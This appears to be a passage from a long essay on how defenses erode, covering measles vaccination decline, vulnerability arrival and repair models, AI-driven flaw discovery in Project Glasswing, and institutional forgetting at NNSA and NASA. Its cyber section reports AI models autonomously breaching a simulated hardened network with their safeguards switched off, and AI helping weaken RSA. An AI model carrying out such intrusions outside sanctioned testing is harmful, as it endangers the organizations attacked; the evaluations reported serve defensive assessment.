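Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025, when the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO regional office that judges these cases, found that measles had circulated there for at least 12 months (PAHO 2025). A year later PAHO withdrew the status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. In each country the same lineage of the virus had spread continuously for a year or more, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

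The loss of measles-elimination status may be temporary. PAHO's director said that Canada had already stopped the chain of transmission that led to its loss of status (quoted in 7 News Belize, *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge*, 2026).

Anyone could see the decline in measles vaccination, because the government publishes the share of kindergartners who have had both doses of the vaccine. That share fell from 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.4% in 2025–2026. This differs from the pessimistic argument, in which nobody corrects a decline because nobody can see it.

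### What three percentage points can do

Two doses of the vaccine prevent about 97% of infections. If a share v of people have had both doses and nobody else is immune, the reproduction number is

R = R₀ × (1 − 0.97v).

Estimates of R₀ for measles range from 12 to 18, and the two ends give very different results:

| Coverage | R if R₀ is 12 | R if R₀ is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 95.2% (2019–2020) | 0.92 | 1.38 |
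| 92.4% (2025–2026) | 1.24 | 1.87 |

If R₀ is 12, the fall in coverage raises R from below 1 to above 1. A drop of less than three points can do this because R depends on the share of people who aren't protected, which grew by more than a third, from 7.7% to 10.4%. Keeping R below 1 requires coverage of 94.5% when R₀ is 12, and 97.4% when it is 18.

If R₀ is 18, R was already well above 1 in 2019–2020, even though New York had just stopped its outbreak and the United States had been free of continuous transmission for twenty years. The true R₀ in American conditions may be near the lower end of the range, and the calculation is crude.

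Kindergarten coverage describes a single year's five-year-olds. Most Americans who grew up before the vaccine had measles and are immune, while babies usually can't have their first dose until they are a year old. The six classes that started school after 2019–2020 make up only 6 or 7% of the population, so their lower coverage has barely changed the country's overall immunity. Their lower coverage still matters because young children spend so much time together. The records are also imperfect, since states collect them differently and some children without paperwork have had the vaccine.

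The formula also assumes that people mix evenly, so that a child in Idaho is as likely to meet a child from West Virginia as one from the same school. Coverage in 2025–2026 was 75.2% in Idaho and 98.9% in West Virginia. With an R₀ of 12, those rates give an R of 3.2 in Idaho and 0.5 in West Virginia.

Clusters within a state can be worse. Suppose that 5% of a country's people live in communities where only half are vaccinated, and that 97.6% of everyone else is. National coverage is then 95.2%, the same as in 2019–2020. But if the two groups rarely meet, R is about 6 inside the communities and 0.6 outside them. This is roughly how New York could have a large outbreak in a well-vaccinated country. The 2026 epidemic was also uneven. Pennsylvania had 1,529 of the 5,182 cases counted by early November, according to *United States measles cases 2026* (2026).

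However, Michaud cites research that found vaccination coverage fell in 78% of US counties, with the county average dropping from 93.9% in 2019 to 91.3% in 2024. More places can probably now sustain an outbreak, and infections that start in one place have more places to spread.

### Did Americans forget measles?

Complacency is the obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. *Risk of disease and willingness to vaccinate in the United States* (2020), a national survey, found that people's willingness to vaccinate varied with the number of local cases. During New Mexico's 99-case outbreak in 2025, vaccine uptake rose by 55%, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). Some of the families who vaccinated during the outbreak must have been willing all along and needed only a reason to do it then.

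Forgetting fits the timing less well. Measles had been rare for years by 2011, when kindergarten coverage was 94.7%, and coverage was slightly higher in 2019–2020. American parents kept vaccinating for twenty years after measles stopped spreading, much longer than homeowners keep extra insurance after a flood. Parents in 2015 had as little experience of the disease as parents in 2022. Forgetting may have made people easier to frighten about the vaccine, but something else must explain why coverage began to fall around 2020.

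Distrust is a more plausible explanation. Michaud links the decline to falling trust in health authorities, and reports that in 2025 almost 20% of adults thought it probably or definitely true that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles. In the vaccination game, these people have an r above 1 and would refuse the vaccine even in the middle of an epidemic. They mistakenly fear the vaccine more than the disease, so complacency doesn't explain their refusal.

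School records also suggest that forgetting is not the main cause. American schools generally require the vaccine unless a family has an exemption. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) notes that medical exemptions have not risen since 2019–2020, so the whole increase comes from families with religious or personal objections. The share of kindergartners with any exemption rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in 2025–2026, after the Texas outbreak had been in the news for months. If forgetting were the main cause, the outbreak should have reduced exemptions. But 2,289 cases is about one for every 150,000 Americans, and parents far from Texas could reasonably think their child's risk was small.

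Gavi's *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices* argues that refusal follows predictably when a family's incentives conflict with everyone else's, and isn't simply about misinformation. The conflict is real, but the first table suggests that it would reduce coverage only slightly among parents who understood the risks. Incentives and misinformation do far more damage together, because someone who has never seen measles has little to weigh against a frightening story about the vaccine.

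Some children are unprotected even though their parents did not refuse vaccination. The CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* reports that about 280,000 kindergartners lacked proof of both doses in 2025–2026, but only about 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine. At least 125,000 therefore had no exemption. Some had lost their records, and others were behind on their shots or had trouble getting to a doctor. Children who started kindergarten in 2025 were due their first dose in 2021, when the pandemic was still disrupting routine appointments.

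Official messages changed between the two big outbreaks. In 2019 the head of the CDC and President Trump both urged parents to vaccinate. In 2025, Michaud writes, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. downplayed the risks of measles and gave mixed messages about the vaccine. In January 2026 the CDC's deputy director called the outbreaks "just the cost of doing business" and described refusing the vaccine as a matter of personal freedom. A later CDC director called the vaccine "absolutely safe", and the health department says that Kennedy also recommends it. These messages can't have started the decline, since coverage had been falling for years before Kennedy took office, but they may have weakened the response. The deputy director's remark is closer to a deliberate decision than to complacency, because it accepts the outbreaks as a tradeoff.

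Cuts to state and local health departments probably did more to weaken the response to outbreaks than to lower vaccination coverage. A department with fewer staff traces fewer contacts and holds fewer vaccination clinics. New York's success in 2019 depended on this work as well as on fines.

Canada had 5,463 measles cases in 2025, about 20 times as many per person as the United States, without Kennedy or the American cuts. National politics may have made the American epidemic worse, but a country can evidently lose control of measles for other reasons. A researcher quoted in CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025) mentioned a shortage of family doctors and reduced funding and outreach to religious and rural communities. Canada's outbreaks, like the American ones, were concentrated where vaccination was low.

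Some of this is complacency in the sense used here. A parent who skips the vaccine because measles has gone away is complacent, even though they may be right about the risk to that child. A health department is also complacent if it stops visiting a community with low coverage because there hasn't been an outbreak there lately. But distrust better explains the timing and the rise in exemptions, and reminding people how bad measles is would do little for parents who are afraid of the vaccine.

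### Updates, air filters and defaults

Other defenses in a hardened world would also depend on millions of people doing something small, but people's reasons to take part would differ. A company has a selfish reason to install security updates even if other companies have installed theirs, because their updates don't deter a hacker who wants its files in particular. A restaurant owner has less reason to install an air filter, because the owner pays for it while most of the benefit goes to customers and the people they would have infected later. That reason is weak even during an epidemic, and weaker in a year without one.

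One remedy is to make protection the default, so that it stays on unless somebody turns it off. A browser that updates itself protects people who have never thought about security, and a building code that requires good ventilation protects everyone who goes inside. School vaccination rules do this only partly. Parents still have to take their child to a clinic, but refusing also takes some effort, because they need an exemption.

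Defaults work well against complacency, because people who have forgotten the threat don't think to switch off the defense, but they work much less well against distrust. American vaccination coverage held up under school vaccination rules for two decades while measles faded from memory, then fell as more families opted out. People could likewise turn off automatic updates if a bad one wiped their files, or if they came to believe that the updates were spying on them. Bauch and Earn expect coverage to be hard to restore after a vaccine scare, even when the fear has largely gone. If software users behave similarly, a company could lose their cooperation for years after one bad update.

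A default also makes fewer people responsible for upkeep. Someone at the browser company has to keep writing the updates, and a lapse there exposes every user at once. If opting out is very hard, the arrangement starts to look like the central control that Buterin hoped a defended world could avoid. New York stopped its outbreak with fines, which work, but people who vaccinate to avoid a fine are not adopting the defense freely.

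Built-in and voluntary defenses can also support each other. In the calculation for 2025–2026, R was 1.24 with an R₀ of 12. Ventilation that removed a fifth of transmission would bring R back to just under 1, even if no more parents vaccinated their children. With an R₀ of 18, ventilation would have to remove almost half of transmission, which would be hard to achieve through a building code, especially as measles also spreads easily at home.

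## New flaws, old equipment and the rate of repair

Computer security can weaken even when everyone keeps doing maintenance. A hospital may install every update on the day it comes out. But it also buys new software with new flaws, and it may keep using a scanner for years after the manufacturer stops fixing its software. Whether the hospital becomes safer depends on how fast flaws arrive and how fast people remove them.

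### Arrivals and repairs

Let V be the number of security flaws in a large collection of software. Let λ be the number of new flaws that arrive each month, and let μ be the *repair rate*, the share of existing flaws that people fix in a month. V then changes according to

dV/dt = λ − μV.

When V is low, more flaws arrive than people fix, so V rises. Repairs rise with it, because μ is a share of V, until they match arrivals at

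V = λ/μ.

With 100 new flaws a month and a repair rate of 20% a month, the number of unrepaired flaws, V, settles at 100/0.2 = 500. The total then barely changes from month to month, but only because people keep fixing flaws.

Now suppose that a budget cut halves the repair rate to 10%. V will eventually double to 1,000, but t months after the cut it has only reached 1,000 − 500e^(−0.1t):

| Months after the cut | Flaws | Share of the eventual increase |
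|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 3 | about 630 | 26% |
| 6 | about 730 | 45% |
| 12 | about 850 | 70% |
| 24 | about 950 | 91% |

Someone who reviewed the cut after three months would see only a quarter of the eventual damage, even if they could count the flaws. Tuberculosis cases similarly lagged behind the loss of federal money, but by years instead of months. Recovery is faster. Once the repair rate is back at 20%, V takes about three and a half months to fall halfway from 1,000 to 500, compared with seven months to rise halfway from 500 to 1,000. But the people who used to make the repairs must still be available.

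The equation assumes that the same staff will fix twice as many flaws when there are twice as many to fix. That is reasonable for finding flaws, which are easier to find when there are more of them, but much less so for writing the fixes. If a team can write at most 100 fixes a month and 110 flaws arrive each month, the backlog grows by at least ten a month and never levels off.

### Does software get safer with age?

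If developers stopped adding to a program but kept fixing it, λ would be zero and V could only fall, so old software would be the safest kind. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that this happens in practice. He could not rule out from his data that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. A constant rate would mean that the program had so many flaws that fixing them hardly reduced the supply, and that much security work achieved very little.

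Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced 140 flaws reported between 1998 and 2005 back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62%) had been present since the first version in the study. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using the one statistical model that fitted the data well, they estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which would leave roughly 40.

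OpenBSD's old code got safer, but slowly. The median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years. If flaws disappeared at a constant rate, that would mean a repair rate of about 2% a month, a tenth of the rate in the example. At that rate, 100 new flaws a month would lead to a V of about 4,600 instead of 500. Both estimates are rough, because models with a constant repair rate did not fit the OpenBSD data.

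A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure how hard people were looking. Software may have few known flaws only because nobody has searched for them. In 2014, a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Developers then found and fixed 91 flaws in it by the end of 2016.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became safer over time, which makes Rescorla's worry less likely to be justified for these two programs, though today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. Flaws didn't last as long in Firefox as in OpenBSD, but Firefox had almost ten times as many for its size, and faster repair didn't make up for the difference.

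This suggests putting the effort into new code. Google did this with Android, leaving much of the old code in place and writing more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Engineers were still finding and fixing such flaws in the old code, but they were adding far fewer. Lowering λ is a more durable gain than raising μ, because nobody has to fund repairs for flaws that were never introduced.

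AI could raise or lower λ, because the number of new flaws is the amount of new code multiplied by the flaws per line, and AI changes both. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 AI models, and 45% of the results contained a known type of security flaw. Models have improved a lot since then, so this figure may be out of date, but they also write far more code. If AI lets a company write five times as much code with half as many flaws per line, λ still rises to two and a half times its previous level.

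### Equipment that nobody updates

The repair rate of 20% is an average, and for some devices the rate is zero. Once a manufacturer goes out of business or stops supporting a device, any remaining flaw stays until somebody throws the device away. The forgotten routers that hacking groups have exploited no longer get fixes. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of computers still ran it.

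A small share of such equipment can account for most of the flaws. Suppose that ten of the 100 new flaws each month are in devices that never receive updates and stay in use for ten years. The number of flaws from the other 90 a month levels off at 90/0.2 = 450. The ten a month in the devices without updates accumulate for 120 months and reach 1,200, nearly three-quarters of all the flaws.

Doubling the repair rate for everything else would then cut the total only from 1,650 to 1,425. Replacing the neglected devices after five years instead of ten would cut it to 1,050. Laws that make manufacturers support their products longer would also help by moving devices out of the neglected group. But the owner of an old device often has little reason to replace it, since it still works and the people harmed when hackers take it over may be strangers.

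Even a supported product stays vulnerable until the fix reaches it. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked completely genuine. wolfSSL's developers fixed it, but the library runs in cars, industrial control systems and small connected devices, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. Owners of these products depend on the manufacturers to pass the fix on, and may not know that the products contain wolfSSL.

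More fixes also mean more work for everyone who has to install them. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, and a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual. Many industrial plants patch less than once a month, so for them faster releases mostly mean more patches to install at the next shutdown. Nearly 5% of security fixes in open-source projects damage the software, and 7% don't fully fix the flaw, so it is reasonable for a plant manager to test patches before installing them.

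### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software before models like Mythos spread, has tested what happens to repair when finding flaws suddenly becomes much easier. In the open-source part of the project, Anthropic's models search widely used programs for flaws, and outside security firms check many of the results. Anthropic or one of the firms reports the flaws privately to the maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after each program's code.

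By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on to a security mailing list. The latest figures from Anthropic (2026) are for November 2:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
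| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched has doubled, but the number waiting for a patch has tripled. Over these five months maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100, which is about 3% of the waiting flaws each month. If reports kept arriving at that rate and maintainers kept patching 3% of the backlog each month, it would level off at around 20,000. If 100 fixes a month is the most these maintainers can manage, the backlog would keep growing for as long as reports came in at that rate.

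The right comparison for the 97 patches is the 1,596. Some accounts, such as The Next Web's, instead compare them with more than 10,000 serious flaws, which makes the gap look even worse than it is. Roughly 50 companies and other partners found most of those flaws in their own software, and Anthropic has not published how many they fixed.

Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few flaws: most of the reports were still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows for a fix, Anthropic had probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them, and the maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported before May 22, about 60% of those early reports would have had no patch more than five months later, though that share would be lower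 if Anthropic has since withdrawn some of them or recognized them as duplicates.

Overload is the best-supported explanation. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports to give them time to design patches. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were also receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people, and had to read each one to find out whether it was any good. By November they had not responded to about 1,450 of Anthropic's reports.

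None of this looks like complacency. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, one of Anthropic's partners, writes that maintainers have never been under more stress and that sorting and fixing bugs isn't what they had in mind when they first contributed code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models and donated $4 million in cash to organizations that support open-source security. The credits will help maintainers most if the models can write good patches as well as find flaws. Zemlin reports that a leading Linux developer, skeptical at first, now considers some AI-written patches "pretty good".

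Flaws get fixed much faster when the organization that finds them also owns the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws before releasing the new version. Anthropic released a tool that lets business customers search their own code, and within three weeks they had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then. These companies have paid staff and can decide for themselves what to fix first. A volunteer who maintains a small component in the evenings has neither advantage, though thousands of companies may depend on that component.

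### Doubts about the Glasswing figures

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was glad that the project was finding flaws but thought it strange that people had patched almost none of them. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote. He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

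Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public record nearly five months into the project. Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In November, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explained that three of its totals had fallen since October because many reported flaws had turned out to duplicate Anthropic's own findings.

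The disagreement about severity helps explain the low number of patches. A maintainer who thinks half of the "serious" reports are minor will reasonably leave those for later. Overload and exaggerated severity can explain most of what puzzled Schneier without anything suspicious going on, but outsiders can't confirm this while so many details remain secret. The secrecy makes sense because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Most of the flaws seem to be real. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and confirmed 94%, although the 94% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decide never to fix.

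A long list of unpatched flaws doesn't mean the software has become less safe, because the flaws were there before anyone listed them. Suppose a flaw normally takes 30 months to find, one month to fix and four more for users to install the fix. With 100 new flaws a month, 3,000 are hidden at any time and 500 are known but not yet patched everywhere. If AI cuts the time to find a flaw to one month, people find about 1,900 in the first month instead of the usual 100. The total number of hidden and known flaws has hardly changed, but maintainers have 19 times as many to fix that month. If they can work through them, the hidden flaws fall from 3,000 to 100 and the software ends up far safer.

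Attackers could get a similar model while the backlog of flaws is still long. Anthropic expects other companies to build such models soon, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". Clearing the backlog once would not be enough for that, because it will fill up again unless developers also catch new flaws before release. Anthropic thinks its models will eventually let them do this.

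### Unchanged systems and stronger attackers

V counts every flaw, but attackers can use only some of them, and that share can grow even if the software doesn't change. Suppose V stays at 500 and attackers can use 2% of the flaws, which gives them ten. If better tools raise the share to 10%, they have 50, and a security team that works as hard as before is five times as exposed. To get back to ten, defenders would have to reduce V to 100, which means raising the repair rate from 20% to 100% a month, so that the average flaw lasts one month instead of five.

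Encryption is one example. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of *factoring* a very large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to make it. The longer the number, measured in bits, the harder it is to factor. US standards moved away from 1,024-bit keys more than ten years ago, but some old systems still use them. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number, the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

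Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, then found two ways to make 1,024-bit RSA easier to attack. One makes it easier to forge digital signatures, and the other makes it easier to factor keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A factory controller with a 1,024-bit key gave less protection in November than it had in August, though nobody had changed it. Its owner might have been careless to keep it that long, but the discovery of the new attacks determined when its protection declined.

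Even people who kept up with maintenance and replaced their short encryption keys years ago may soon have to upgrade again. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer methods. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

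The government has not named the affected methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the agency in charge of civilian encryption standards has released only one statement, with no technical details. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more have had to promise secrecy. An ordinary company therefore knows that something may need replacing, but not what or how urgently, which makes the expense hard to justify to whoever controls the budget.

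The UK AI Security Institute has measured the effect of stronger attackers more directly, by testing different AI models against the same defenses. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, without human help.

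GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 on a network that had kept out an earlier model every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

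The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the models a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. A company with alert staff might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. The result therefore shows that hardening alone can lose its value within months, but not that hardened networks are now defenseless. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

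Safeguards on public models give defenders some time, but perhaps not much. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap had since narrowed, though it doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they did, defenders would have less than a year between seeing a new kind of attack in a laboratory and facing it from anyone with enough computing power. Many organizations that run industrial equipment would complete only a few rounds of patching in that time.

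Weakened control programs seem to have brought malaria back more often than resistance to drugs or insecticides did. In computer security, new flaws may be a bigger problem than weakened effort. A network can become less safe over time even with steady effort, which was often enough to hold malaria down.

### Fewer people at the cyber agency

The US government cut its defenses as these threats grew, though it had reason to expand them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal computers and infrastructure such as power grids and water utilities, and it warns organizations about flaws that attackers can exploit. Those warnings help security teams decide what to fix first, which matters more as the list of known flaws grows.

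CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. President Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to another $707 million and 766 jobs. The agency never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and other agencies got access to Claude Mythos Preview before it did.

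The pessimistic argument about success doesn't explain these cuts, because CISA had not made cyberattacks so rare that people forgot about them. The threat was in the news while the cuts went on. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who called the 2020 election the most secure ever held. If that is right, the motive was political resentment. The cuts were deliberate, and they also count against the idea that effort follows visible threat, because effort fell as the threat became more visible.

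It is hard to tell how much security the country lost. Some experts doubted that CISA protected infrastructure well even before the cuts, and no one has published a repair rate for the organizations it advises. The agency's acting director has told employees that it plans to hire more than 300 people for essential roles, which would replace only part of the staff it lost. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom at the agency to share threat information with, and new employees will need time to rebuild those contacts.

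## How institutions forget what kept them safe

When an agency loses a third of its staff, as CISA did, a later budget can pay for replacements, but the new people won't know what the old ones knew. *Institutional forgetting* is the loss of an organization's practical knowledge through staff turnover, disuse or lost records. It often happens when money is short, as it probably did in the health departments that lost 51,000 jobs after 2008. But an agency can also lose the ability to do its job while keeping its full budget. That decline is harder to notice, because the agency's accounts show only what it spends.

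### Experience that wears off

Aircraft manufacturers count the hours of work that go into each plane, which gives an unusually exact record of a factory's ability. The count normally falls as workers gain experience. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's figures for the L-1011 TriStar, a large airliner built in the 1970s and early 1980s. The hours per plane fell at first, then rose after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, even though the factory had by then built more than a hundred TriStars.

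If experience only accumulated, the hours should have kept falling. Benkard therefore allowed experience to fade. Let E be the factory's stock of experience, counted in planes, and q the number of planes it builds in a month. Then

E next month = 0.96 × E this month + q.

His estimate of about 0.96 means the factory lost about 4% of its experience every month, or 39% a year. If it built no new planes, it would lose half its experience in about 17 months. With steady production, experience levels off at 25 months' output, because the factory then loses as much each month as it gains.

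How much this matters depends on how far experience speeds up the work. An old rule of thumb in the industry is that doubling experience cuts the hours per plane by 20%. Combining that rule with Benkard's rate of loss gives:

| Time without production | Experience left | Hours per plane, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 9% | 2.2 times |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 4.8 times |

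The last two rows extend the estimate far beyond its evidence, because Lockheed slowed production but didn't halt it for years. Lockheed also introduced a new version of the plane, and Benkard found that experience with one version helped only partly with another. Slower production also doesn't necessarily mean careless work. Still, the vaccine-making equipment in Buterin's 2042 scene might stand idle for ten years between emergencies, and its operators would need to work quickly when one came. Automation could make the problem worse by leaving people with less practice.

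### Remaking Fogbank

The US nuclear weapons program seems to have lost knowledge as well as speed. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began refurbishing the W76, a warhead that submarines carry. The work required a secret material called Fogbank, which the program had last made in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that NNSA no longer knew how to make it. The program had kept few records, almost all the experts had retired or left, and the only part of the old production line that remained was a small pilot plant.

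NNSA spent an estimated $2.1 billion on refurbishing weapons from 2003 to 2008, so it was not short of money overall. It also knew of the danger. It had listed Fogbank among the program's highest risks and had a sensible plan to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of test runs, practice in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute in case both failed.

In 2000, NNSA dropped the substitute for Fogbank, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. It had warned against this assumption, "we did it before so we can do it again", in its own review of an earlier warhead. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons, and resumed only in 2004. The factory opened a year late, which halved the time to relearn how to make Fogbank. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, so the people building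 it were out of practice too.

In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on stand-by, which included maintaining the technicians' skills.

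NNSA rejects this account. In a statement published in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denies ever forgetting the recipe. It says that it deliberately closed the production line in the early 1990s, and that retirements then made it harder to build a new one. In another commentary, the Center argues that poor planning and management had at least as much to do with the trouble as the loss of trained workers. The auditors' timeline partly supports the Center's argument, since the factory's one-year delay matches the program's. But the plan allowed two years for relearning because there was so much to relearn, and bad management used up that time.

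NNSA may also have been right that it still had the recipe. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, sums up a Los Alamos laboratory article on how the problem was solved as "It's the impurity, stupid!" The people who wrote the recipe may not have known that the impurity was there or that it mattered, so even complete records of what they knew could have left it out.

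### Damage that came to seem normal

An organization can have full records and experienced staff and still forget what the records mean. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, people at NASA knew that the seals in its booster rockets had a history of damage, but they no longer took the damage as a warning.

Each space shuttle booster was built in sections, with rubber O-rings in the joints to hold in hot gas. The designers assumed that the gas would not damage the rings. When it did, engineers analyzed the joint, concluded that it could tolerate some erosion, and relied on a second ring as backup. They then treated further erosion as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' range of accepted damage to "an elastic waistband".

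The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. People accept a small departure from the standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings didn't stop it. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by flights with little or none. Others looked weak, because they arose in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. The rest were so frequent that they became routine.

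A launch in January 1985 gave the clearest warning. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three exceptionally cold nights, and hot gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but getting it was a low priority because such weather was rare in Florida. A year later, a month after NASA had closed the O-ring problem in its tracking system, severe cold was forecast for *Challenger*'s launch. Engineers raised concerns in a teleconference the night before, but they had no test results to support them, and managers approved the launch.

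The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but that was weak evidence that it was safe. Even with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight, it would have had about a 38% chance of completing 24 safe flights.

This isn't quite complacency as defined here, because NASA's effort did not obviously fall. NASA reviewed the O-rings repeatedly before flights, in meetings designed to challenge the engineers' conclusions. But each level of review depended on analysis from the level below, so the reviews mostly confirmed the judgment they were supposed to test. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, because the organization's structure kept people from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody hid it on purpose.

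### Columbia, 17 years later

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. On the way home hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and another crew of seven died. Investigators found that the foam had much the same history as the O-rings. The design didn't allow for foam strikes, but after enough harmless ones NASA treated them as a maintenance matter, mainly replacing tiles. When a large piece damaged part of a booster in October 2002, managers gave the incident a lower priority than similar earlier ones and put off the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

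Knowledge lost through turnover also played a part. During the flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage. They were new to the job because Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that this was the first mission for which the Houston team was solely responsible. Crater predicted that the foam could have penetrated the heat shield. The team discounted the prediction because Crater usually overestimated damage, though they had no experience of strikes this large. They didn't make full use of their more experienced colleagues in California, partly because of contract arrangements. NASA staff asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained them.

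After *Challenger*, NASA tracked faults over time, let engineers take part in every level of review, and set up a new safety office at headquarters. But the office never got the direct authority over safety staff that the *Challenger* investigation had called for, and safety teams still got their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA later handed more work to contractors while cutting the staff who supervised them.

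Vaughan writes that laxity and forgetting are the usual explanation when safety reforms decay, but that nobody can know how far they apply to NASA, because decisions by the White House and Congress also undermined the reforms there. Some of the decline is therefore due to the budget cuts described in earlier sections.

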